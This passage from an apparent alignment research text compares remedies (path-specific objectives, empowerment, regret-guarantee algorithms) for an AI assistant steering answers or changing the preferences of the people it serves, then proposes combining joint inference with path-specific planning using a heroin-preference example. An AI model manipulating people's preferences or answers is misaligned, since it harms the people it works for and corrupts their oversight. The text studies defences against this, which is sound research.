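| Path-specific objectives | Removes the motive to steer answers, but not errors about ordinary ones | Not fixed | Removes the motive for states the designer marked as delicate, but not accidental influence |
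| Empowerment | Does not arise, because the AI infers no preferences | Avoids a false Q, but may pursue the wrong thing | Not fixed |
| Algorithms with regret guarantees | Does not arise if the assistant sees the true reward | Does not arise if the assistant sees the true reward | Outside the guarantee if the AI can change preferences |

Some of these remedies could make up for each other's weaknesses. Path-specific planning failed when 70 per cent of sober people said they liked heroin, because Q was wrong about sober people's answers. Joint inference could correct Q for those answers, since the designer has plenty of data on them and a fair idea of the likely biases. Path-specific planning would then handle the answers of drugged people, about which the designer knows much less.
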